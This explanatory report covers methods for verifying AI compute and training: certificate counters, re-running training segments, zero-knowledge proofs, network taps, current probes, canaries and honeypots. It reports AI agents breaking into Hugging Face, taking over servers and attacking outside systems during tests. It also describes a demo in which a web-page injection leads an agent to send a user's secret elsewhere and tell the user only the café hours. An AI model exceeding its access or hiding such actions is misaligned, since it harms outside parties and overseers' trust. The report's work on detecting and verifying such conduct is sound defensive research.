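A certificate gives no information about work that the chips never certified, so a Prover could submit valid certificates for nine jobs and conceal a tenth job. Baker and colleagues suggest four remedies, which a Verifier could combine.

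The simplest way to detect missing certificates is a counter. Each chip keeps a running total of its certificates in storage that only the approved system software can change, and reports the total in a fresh, digitally signed message. If the total is 412 and the Prover has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. A variant keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which is erased when the chip loses power, so the chip must also show that it has been running without interruption.

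Another remedy is compute accounting, in which the Verifier compares the computing the Prover has explained with what its chips could have done. Each certificate would include the chip-hours the job used. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example had 7.2 million chip-hours available in the month. Suppose the certificates add up to 6.9 million. Repairs and idle time may account for the other 300,000, but at 40% utilisation those chip-hours would allow 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than it took to train GPT-3. A gap of about 4% is therefore tolerable only if the Verifier is looking for the largest training runs.

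The last option is licensing, in which chips would periodically send in their certificates and lose some functions if no confirmation came back in time. This gives the Prover a strong reason not to withhold anything, but it also gives whoever sends the confirmations the power to cripple another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the Prover grants its own licences and the Verifier can only watch.

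Shiina and colleagues found that a company could show users an incomplete log even when every machine passes attestation. The company could run two genuine copies of the same logging software, record events in one and show users the other. Both copies would pass because both run the expected program. Their system, CORDE, gives each log a unique key. Users confirm that the AI service is bound to that key before they send any data, and check for the same key when they read the log.

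CORDE also blocks data derived from a user's prompts from leaving the protected environment until the log confirms that it has recorded the contents, the recipient and the reason. Shiina and colleagues tested this on an H100 in Azure with 723 agent tasks. It made the average task 0.44% slower, and all 13,402 requests that reached outside services matched an entry in the log. So keeping a complete record of what an agent sends out need not slow it much, at least for a 32-billion-weight model running in one virtual machine.

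### Repeating part of the work

A Verifier can also test a record by repeating some of the work. For a training run, this requires a training transcript, which includes the code, the settings, the data in training order, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), re-running part of a transcript can verify practically every property of a run, since the transcript contains everything that went into the run.

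Under Proof-of-Learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the verifier repeats randomly chosen segments of a training run, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Each segment lies between two neighbouring checkpoints. The verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one.

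The chance of catching a fraud depends on how much of the transcript is false. If the Prover made up a fraction s of the segments and the Verifier re-runs k of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, derived this formula for their own version of the scheme, and their measurements roughly agreed with it. It gives these numbers:

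| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The formula doesn't include the length of the run. For a run of 100,000 segments, 230 checks would repeat only 0.23% of the work. The Prover must commit to the checkpoints before it learns which segments the Verifier will check, so SciCheck chooses them with a random number generated after the commitment.

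Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on 2,700 runs, some honest and some with corrupted training, false data labels or invented results. It wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4% of the honest runs, depending on the type of model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of rejections that were justified, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect. These are good results, but the models had at most 500,000 weights, while Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion, about 800,000 times as many. At a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, a Verifier who checked 500 honest runs a year would falsely accuse Provers 22 times, which would be hard to manage between hostile governments.

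SciCheck used 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as a full retraining. Most of this went to the Verifier's complete reference run, which is needed for a separate statistical test. Re-running the chosen segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The statistical test could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics, so only re-running segments caught the fabricated runs. A Verifier of frontier models could probably skip the reference run, but would lose a quick way to screen for some kinds of tampering.

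A transcript can pass all these checks and still be false. Re-running the recorded steps shows that they lead to the recorded model, which Baker and colleagues call faithfulness, but not that the Prover took those steps. Later research, summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, found that a dishonest Prover could construct logs that passed Proof-of-Learning using less computing power than honest training. The Verifier therefore also wants uniqueness, meaning that nobody could in practice have produced the transcript without doing the training.

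Choi and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with proof of training data. Their protocol requires the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that the Prover can't pick convenient ones. The Verifier also tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data just used to train it, as happens in real training. Baker and colleagues call these powerful defences, but note that experiments have been limited and that someone may find a new attack. The random ordering, like Shavit's hash of the training data, doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

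Both sides have to trust the computers that re-run a transcript, as in Shavit's design. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the Verifier supplies and operates, in a building where the Prover controls everything that goes out. The transcript goes in and only a short verdict leaves. This avoids relying on security features in the Prover's own chips. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that such features may not be good enough against a well-resourced state.

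As with certificates, the Verifier still has to rule out work that the Prover never declared, but without certificates it doesn't know how many chip-hours each job took. It can estimate them by using the accounting formula in reverse, working from FLOP to chip-hours. Suppose re-running confirms a declared run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for all 7.2 million chip-hours. But if the Verifier believes a competent developer would reach 50%, it accounts for only 5.76 million. The remaining 20% could have gone to a secret project or been lost to inefficient code. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic estimates of what developers can achieve and helping honest Provers to reach them. Power meters and other sensors outside the chip could reduce the uncertainty further.

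### Why two honest runs can differ

Re-running a segment on AI chips often doesn't give the same answer, mainly because of rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the fours to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many parts that work at the same time, and the parts can finish in a different order on each run. In training, each step builds on the last, so these tiny differences can grow.

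Baker and colleagues conclude that exact replication is feasible for running a finished model, and they found a remedy for each obstacle they examined. The Prover can record the seeds of its random number generators. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each input, and which part can depend on the other inputs in the batch, so the Verifier has to replay whole batches. Integer arithmetic removes most rounding problems. Hardware faults are rare enough that repeating a suspicious calculation will deal with them.

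Training is harder, though developers can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. For models so large that chips must share the work of a single layer, existing fixed-order settings reduce the communication speed between chips by 64 to 89%. The paper proposes writing new software for this case.

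The alternative is to accept small differences. SciCheck's Verifier re-runs segments of its own training to measure how far honest results drift, then sets a tolerance. A loose tolerance leaves more room for cheating, and a strict one produces more false alarms. According to Baker and colleagues, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating in some experiments, but nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

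### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a Prover convince a Verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that certain code and data produced a certain model while keeping all three secret, and no one would need a trusted cluster. Checking the proof takes little time, but producing it is difficult, especially for training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is a long and often randomised process that takes far more computation than producing a single answer from a finished model.

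Kaizen, one of the better-known systems, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier that is tiny by today's standards. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as a reason not to prove the training of language models step by step.

Researchers have reduced the computation needed for proofs by proving less, as in LoRA fine-tuning, where a developer freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds and that the Verifier can check the proof in under 8 milliseconds. At the faster rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days.

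In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the model scored. Proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use this to confirm that a model passes a safety test without seeing the weights. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model or what the model did outside the test.

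Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs for the main training run of a frontier model are within reach. Earlier systems convert a model's arithmetic into exact whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The new design would check the chips' own rounded arithmetic, but only at random points. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results. The auditor later picks a step and asks for proofs of 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from one of those results. If 1% of the numbers in that result were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 1 in 10^20.

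They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, not counting the cost of producing the proofs. They contrast this with an estimate, attributed to Baker and colleagues, that older methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. A working demonstration would take around 36 months.

That schedule depends on solving thirteen open problems. According to the paper, the riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. The paper states that nobody has demonstrated this, but it also credits an earlier system with proving training for models with tens of millions of weights, so the claim presumably refers to proofs that use the chips' actual arithmetic. The design also needs recording devices on the data-centre network, and it doesn't yet cover reinforcement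 learning or mixtures of experts, which more and more frontier models use. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are practical for some fine-tuning and for tests of finished models. A Verifier who wants to check a frontier training run would have to re-run parts of it.

### What an investigator could learn about an incident

Even a plain allocation log might have helped settle why the agents' edits to the German wiki stopped on 22 June. Its list of jobs could show whether a batch of tests ended that day, and perhaps whether someone had cancelled it early, though it would not mention the wiki.

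Certificates could also help prove that something did not happen. Weight snapshots could have missed a server that kept running during OpenAI's two-day pause in early July. Chip-hour totals would be too coarse to confirm the pause, since a server with eight chips is only 0.08% of a 10,000-chip cluster. A counter could confirm the pause, because even one missing certificate would leave a gap in the count.

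An accurate certificate can still describe a run that went badly wrong. In Anthropic's incidents, certificates could have confirmed that the right model received the right prompts from the right test software. Shiina and colleagues note that running software in a protected environment doesn't in itself restrict its network traffic. Unless the measurements included the network settings, the certificate would have been the same whether the connection was open or closed.

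A transcript of what the agents wrote and did is much more informative, provided that nobody, including the agents, has altered it. If OpenAI had set up its models for exact replication, an investigator of the Hugging Face break-in could feed the recorded inputs and random seeds back into the same model and compare its outputs with the transcript, where an edited passage would not match. Replies from outside computers can't be reproduced this way, so they would need other protection, such as hashes deposited at the time.

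Like Shavit's random inspections, random re-running would probably miss an incident, because a break-in may occupy only a few transcripts out of millions.

The transcripts must also still exist. The obstacle to keeping them is privacy rather than money. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data costs on the order of 0.01% of the cost of running the model on it, but they suggest that, for privacy, companies might keep usage data for only a few days when nothing seems amiss. A few days would have been far too short for Anthropic's January incident.

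Confidentiality could also hide an incident. If a trusted cluster releases only a verdict on whether the record is accurate, the Verifier could confirm every step of an evaluation without learning that the model had broken into a company. To detect the break-in, the two sides would have to agree on a test for signs of an incident and run it inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest that a capable AI model could inspect data there for malicious features. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that scanning on that scale is possible, though Anthropic was searching its own records voluntarily.

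A log of outgoing requests, like CORDE's, would come closer to showing the incident directly. In a demonstration with invented data, a user told an agent a secret, asked it not to pass the secret on, and later asked for a café's opening hours. A web page the agent consulted contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent did so but told the user only the opening hours. The log had already recorded the full request, including the secret and its destination.

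If all the traffic from OpenAI's July evaluation had passed through such a log, the log would have recorded the requests to Hugging Face's servers as the agents made them. CORDE, however, was designed to let customers check what an AI company does with their data. In an internal evaluation the company is its own customer, so an outside Verifier would need to hold the log, or at least receive its hashes while the evaluation was running.

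## Recording devices outside the chip

Chip logs and attestations are hard to use between rival states, because one side has to trust a processor that the other designed, made or controls. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya considers it nearly impossible for rivals to agree on a chip that both trust. Researchers have shown that someone in the factory could plant a flaw by changing the chemistry of a chip's transistors. This adds no circuitry, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronic inspection equipment that both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

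Cankaya therefore wants researchers to put much less effort into such chips and to record what happens around them instead. Each side would rely on its own processors and check the other side's results. Both sides would still need to trust a few parts, but these can be simple enough to inspect. For example, an optical splitter, which copies the signal in a fibre-optic cable by dividing the light, can consist of two glass fibres fused together, with no circuits in which to hide anything.

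### Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a gateway that uses such splitters. The gateway sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, which carry data in packets. Each packet has a header with delivery information and a payload with the contents. Network taps in the gateway copy everything that passes along the cables. The gateway then sorts the copied payloads into groups and computes a hash of each group.

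Only the hashes go to the Verifier, along a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the Prover an identical copy. The Prover has the original data, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides record when each hash arrives.

The gateway also has to prevent the Prover from hiding messages outside the payloads. It forwards packets at fixed times and puts random numbers in the header fields that a sender could fill freely. Neither side would trust numbers chosen by the other, so the Prover and the Verifier generate them together. Each side commits to a binary number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway compares them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the Prover committed to 1011 and the Verifier to 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because neither can change its number after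 seeing the other's.

To check the record later, the Verifier picks a hash and asks the Prover for the data it covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token, a word or piece of a word. If the model wrote a 120-token answer and then a 70-token one, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The Prover must supply both prompts, both answers and a note of where the second answer was cut. These go to a secure facility, which rebuilds the packets, recomputes the hash and re-runs the model on the prompts.

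If enough of these checks pass, the Verifier can be fairly sure that the cluster had no time left for undeclared work. As with re-running parts of a training transcript, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total amount of data.

The Prover has to keep all the data for as long as the Verifier may ask for them. Cankaya and colleagues calculated the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second, on the wasteful assumption that every token has its own packet and hash. The Prover would store 1,260 petabytes a year on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre this size. The Verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, which would cost about €3.6 million at the same price. Hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the number of hashes by a factor of 100. It would also protect the Prover's secrets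 better, since someone might guess a word or two from a hash but not a long passage.

Nobody has built the complete gateway. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. But most of the parts exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The hardware firm Amodo Design has started work on a hashing device to go behind a tap, although its note *Network Traffic Hashing* begins with the question of which parts of a packet to hash.

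The design also has a weakness that better hardware won't fix. A dishonest Prover could send out information in the small differences between a re-run and the original that the Verifier has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak, and they expect it to shrink as developers make their models exactly repeatable.

### What the low-trust system requires

The MIRI working paper includes taps like these in a larger system and lists that system's requirements. Confidential data must never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The equipment has to work with existing AI chips and use parts already on sale, so that installation takes weeks or months instead of years. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

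Physical security comes first, because a tap misses any traffic that goes around it on a second cable. The two sides would continuously monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya does not expect tamper-evident seals alone to be enough against a state.

When the Verifier challenges a hash, the data behind it go to an isolated auditing environment inside the Prover's data centre. The environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster re-runs the work and screens it for forbidden uses. Nothing leaves the environment unless the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the message to the Verifier can contain only the hashes it asked about. Disagreement between the clusters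 is enough to start an investigation.

The audit can take place long after the event, with better software than anyone had at the time. That would suit AI incidents, which companies have sometimes recognised only months later. But the Prover must keep a complete copy of its customers' conversations until the audit, and that copy would be an attractive target for thieves.

A check can fail without anyone having cheated, since a component may have broken or the screening software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate failures, but leaves the procedure open. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to correct it. Some basic questions remain open, including how to install the taps securely and how much of a data centre's traffic comes from AI work. An earlier note by Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility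 of Secure Network Taps*, recommends starting with a pilot on machines that only run models. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data with each other.

### Reading a chip's work from its current

A Verifier can also learn about a chip's work without access to any data. The current an AI chip draws follows a pattern that depends on the job, and a probe clamped around the supply cable can record it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while it trained and ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

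That software learned from labelled examples of training, but a Verifier might not have examples of every way a Prover could disguise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative that needs no such examples. The Prover declares what the chip will do, the Verifier records the current during that work, and a monitor later flags anything that looks different from the recording.

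Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on several days, using one H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The forbidden work was training, either open or disguised in one of five ways. The monitor examined the current in five-second windows. Kimpson set its alarm threshold so that about 5% of separate recordings of declared work would exceed it.

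| Work on the chip | Status | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text | Declared | 0.6% |
| Standing idle | Declared | 0.1% |
| Reading prompts | Declared | 1 of 170 |
| Open training | Forbidden | 100% |
| Disguised training | Forbidden | At least 99.9% |
| Non-AI work | Not declared | 100% |

The figure for reading prompts is probably flattering, because the monitor had learned from the same recordings.

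In a more realistic test, the monitor watched the chip continuously and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of the last five windows. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among normal text generation. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence about false alarms in a busy data centre, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. Although the monitor raised no false alarm in the 28 minutes, the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would be too many if each chip had its own probe, since 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. A real data centre would also run many models under changing loads, and the Verifier would need recordings of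 all of them. Even in Kimpson's small test, a monitor based on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Kimpson also tested what happens when the recordings misrepresent the declared work, either by mistake or because the Prover was dishonest. In some tests the monitor raised alarms almost constantly during permitted work, so a Verifier would notice the problem. In others it raised no alarms, even during hidden training. A lack of alarms is therefore not evidence that the monitor works. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run some training themselves to see whether the monitor reacts.

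An alarm means only that the chip did something other than the declared work. The monitor reacted as strongly to ordinary non-AI calculations as to training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which raises questions but isn't yet a violation.

### How much hidden work an energy reading can rule out

Another approach, which is far less precise, is to estimate how much computing a machine could have done from the energy it used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports energy measurements for an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. Within one common number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A reading of 219 joules could therefore mean anywhere from 100 trillion to 199 trillion operations. Across all formats, the energy per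 operation varied by a factor of nearly 25.

The researchers then calculated the largest amount of hidden work that an energy reading could not rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work that remains possible |
|---|---|
| The energy used, and the amount and number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
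| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known conditions | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was in a working state throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because a chip works faster in simpler number formats. It is a theoretical limit, but in a real test Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have. The limit in the second row applies only if the Verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that speed independently is ready for use. If the Verifier doesn't know the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1.

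Even the last figure may be too high for some purposes. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. Nobody has shown that the limit of 0.059 applies to a whole cluster, but if it did, about 1.5 × 10^25 of those operations could be hidden, which is more than the EU's threshold for a large training run.

These findings are compatible with the H200 results, because an energy total leaves out the pattern of current over time, which the monitor used. The energy study also looked for the worst case, while the H200 tests used five fixed disguises that nobody had adapted to the monitor.

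Chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the resulting pattern in power use can sometimes be detected from outside the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter that measures a whole data centre's power at least twice a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Disguise could hide a run from most five-minute checks, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the best-hidden runs. All the data were simulated, so the method still needs testing in a real data centre, where other equipment may produce a similar pattern.

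### Secrets, cost and readiness

Power measurement may be less intrusive than copying all of a data centre's traffic, depending on the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure, its weights and even users' text. A developer would therefore worry about a fast probe on every chip if a rival owned the probes. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 of their 10 million readings a second, so a slower probe might be an acceptable compromise. A single meter for the whole building should reveal much less.

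The gateway handles far more sensitive data, but the Verifier receives only hashes. The main risk is in the auditing environment, where the Verifier's own machines process the Prover's model weights and customer data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there, and proposes guarding these few racks much more strictly than the rest of the site.

Costs are hard to compare because none of the power studies gives a price for a full installation. One meter per building would presumably be cheap. Probes on individual chips would need inspectors with access to the hardware, probably on site all the time. The gateway's storage costs look manageable, but the estimates leave out guards and the auditing clusters.

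Power measurement is closer to practical use than the gateway. The probes are on sale, and researchers have tested them on real chips, though only one chip at a time. The gateway is still only a design, though most of its parts are proven. Both methods apply only to sites the Verifier knows about and can enter. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect it to become intractable as the sites get smaller, but Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, thinks monitoring electricity grids could reveal many of them.

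### An attack, or only a false declaration

The gateway could have recorded the break-in at Hugging Face, as long as the agents' traffic passed through it. It would have hashed their outgoing requests, so any later change to OpenAI's copy would have caused a mismatch with the hashes. But it would not have raised an alarm, because it doesn't interpret the traffic it records.

Like random re-running, random challenges would probably have missed these requests. If a challenge had included them, only the screening for forbidden uses could have revealed the attack, and the software would have had to tell a real target from a practice one.

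The record would also have been incomplete, because the hashes cover the payloads but not the headers. They would not prove where a message went unless the payload contained the address. Agents also usually contact websites over encrypted connections. Where traffic is still encrypted at the gateway, Cankaya and colleagues expect the Prover to store the keys. If the agents opened their own connections and nobody kept the keys, the record would be reliable, but an investigator could not read the data in it.

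A much simpler check would be possible for tests that are supposed to have no internet access, like those in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. If the test machines had had their own tap and Anthropic had declared that they would send nothing outside, any hash from that tap would have contradicted the declaration. A Verifier could have seen this immediately without reading the traffic.

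A current probe would almost certainly have missed all these incidents. The models were generating text, as their developers would have declared, and there is no reason to expect the current to differ between an attack and a harmless answer. A probe could detect only an incident that changed the type of work the chips do. If agents took over a server, as some did at OpenAI in early July, and used it to start training a model on AI chips, a monitor like Kimpson's could raise an alarm within seconds, provided it works as well in a large cluster as it did on one chip.

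## Canary data and decoy systems

A canary is a distinctive item planted in data or on a network so that its later appearance or use reveals what happened. It needs no equipment in the other side's data centre, unlike a traffic tap or a current probe. A canary in a dataset can show that a developer trained a model on that dataset, while a fake password or decoy server on a network can show that a person or program went where it had no reason to go.

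### The BIG-bench string

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 test tasks for language models. If a developer trains a model on a test's questions and answers, the model's score on that test no longer measures its ability. The researchers who built BIG-bench therefore put a long random identifier in every task. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that this identifier lets people detect whether a model has trained on the test. Developers can also use it to recognise the test files and exclude them from their training data.

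The identifier has more than 10^36 possible values, so no model will produce it by luck. Several models have reproduced it, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This is good evidence that the identifier was in their training data, but weaker evidence that the test itself was, because the identifier is public and people copy it into web pages that contain none of the test's tasks.

The canary string also depends on developers' goodwill. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it is no use against a developer who wants to train on the test to raise a model's score. To catch someone who is hiding something, the planter needs a canary that nobody else knows about.

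### How strongly a model remembers a planted number

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, designed secret canaries for a different purpose. They wanted developers to be able to check whether their models were memorising users' private text. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a model's training data. They then compared how likely the trained model found that sentence with how likely it found the same sentence with each of the other nine-digit numbers. The planted number's position in the resulting list is its rank, and its exposure is:

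exposure = log2(number of possible canaries) − log2(rank of the planted canary)

With nine digits there are a billion possible canaries, counting those that start with zero.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure in bits | Chance of ranking this high in a model that never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

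The last column follows from the definition. If the planter picks the number at random, a model that wasn't trained on it is equally likely to rank it anywhere in the list. This argument fails for a number like 123456789, which is common on the internet. It also fails if the planter plants a thousand numbers and reports only the best result, since that makes a one-in-a-million coincidence roughly a thousand times more likely.

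In the experiment, the planted number ranked as the most likely. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

A high exposure doesn't mean the model will recite the canary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the measure to fine-tuned models, stresses that exposure is a rank and not a probability of recovery. Carlini and colleagues' model gave "0" the highest probability as the first digit, although the canary began with 2. A tester therefore needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Anyone can compute these if the developer has published the weights, but a developer under suspicion may not provide them.

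The other difficulty is that a larger training set dilutes the canary. Carlini and colleagues found that a small translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs had fully memorised a canary after four insertions. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests ways to finish sentences in emails, was trained on far more text. It showed no sign of having memorised a canary that appeared once in a billion sequences, and even after 10,000 insertions the exposure reached only 10.

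Those models are small and old, and canaries have improved since. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed new ones for fine-tuned language models. On a model with half a billion weights, their test detected 49.6% of the planted canaries at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for earlier designs. A single detection at that false-alarm rate is weak evidence, so anyone using this method would plant many canaries. If ten such tests were independent, a model trained on the canaries would test positive on at least three about 94% of the time, and a model not trained on them would do so about once in 9,000 cases.

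### Marks spread through a whole text

Mapmakers used to draw streets that didn't exist to catch rivals who copied their maps. In 2024 Meeus and colleagues tried the same idea on language models. They added invented sequences, called copyright traps, to documents in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sequences that appeared 100 times. With longer sequences that appeared 1,000 times, their test could distinguish a planted sequence from a similar unplanted one about three times in four, where guessing would be right half the time. An author would have to add a lot of invented text to a book to repeat a long sequence that many times.

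A statistical mark is a slight bias spread across many examples, so it needs no conspicuous repetition. Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the idea for images in 2020, calling the marked data "radioactive" because it leaves a trace in any model trained on it. With only 1% of the training images marked, they reported p-values below 1 in 10,000, where the p-value is the chance that a model not trained on marked data would score at least as high. In 2024, Sander and colleagues extended the idea to text and reported p-values below 1 in 100,000 when 5% of the fine-tuning text was marked.

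For text, the mark is usually a watermark. A secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" tokens and the rest, and the model favours the green ones as it writes. The division changes with the preceding tokens. Readers don't notice the mark, but someone with the key can detect it by checking whether the text has more green tokens than chance would produce. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studies how the owner of existing documents could add such a mark by having a model rephrase them.

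To find out whether another model trained on the marked text, the tester shows it the text piece by piece and records which token it ranks as most likely to come next. A model that did not train on the text should pick green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If half of all tokens are green, it would pick an average of 5,000 green tokens in 10,000 predictions. Picking 5,250 would be only a slight bias, but the chance of such a model scoring that high is about 3 in 10 million. With 100 predictions, chance could easily produce the same bias.

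The p-value is reliable only if innocent models pick green tokens no more often than chance. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* shows that this assumption fails for WaterMax, a scheme that doesn't apply its bias token by token. An innocent model whose language resembled that of the marked text would pick green tokens more often than chance, and the test would wrongly flag it. Another approach is to measure how innocent models score. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) does this with models known not to have trained on the marked data. That is harder to establish for other companies' models, because their training data are mostly secret.

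*TextSeal* (2026) lets a company mark its model's answers and recognise them later, even inside a longer document. It is also meant to protect against distillation, which is training another model on those answers. Its basic test gives an exact false-alarm rate for text of any length. Unmarked text of 1,000 tokens scores 1,000 on average. Marked text of the same length scores higher on average, by at least 0.645 times its entropy, a measure of how much freedom the model had in choosing its words.

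If the entropy of those 1,000 tokens is 300, the marked text should average at least 1,194, a score that unmarked text would reach about four times in a billion. If almost every word was predictable and the entropy is 30, the minimum average is 1,019, which unmarked text would reach more than a quarter of the time. The mark is therefore much easier to detect in an essay than in a table of standard phrases. These calculations don't give the chance of catching a developer who mixed a little marked text with trillions of other words.

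### Decoys that record visits by AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system that security researchers put on a network and monitor. It has no real users, so every visitor is suspicious. The dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 accidentally worked a little like a honeypot, but nobody had set it up to distinguish agents from spammers.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers to distinguish AI agents from ordinary attack scripts and human attackers. They hid instructions in the text that the servers displayed, a technique known as prompt injection. An ordinary script ignores such text, while a language model may read and obey it. A human might obey it too, but needs several seconds to read and type, and the AI agents in Reworr and Volkov's own tests typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone would not have identified the AI agents, since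 most scripts were just as fast.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one agent per million attacks. Even eight may be too many, because one visitor that obeyed the hidden instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person.

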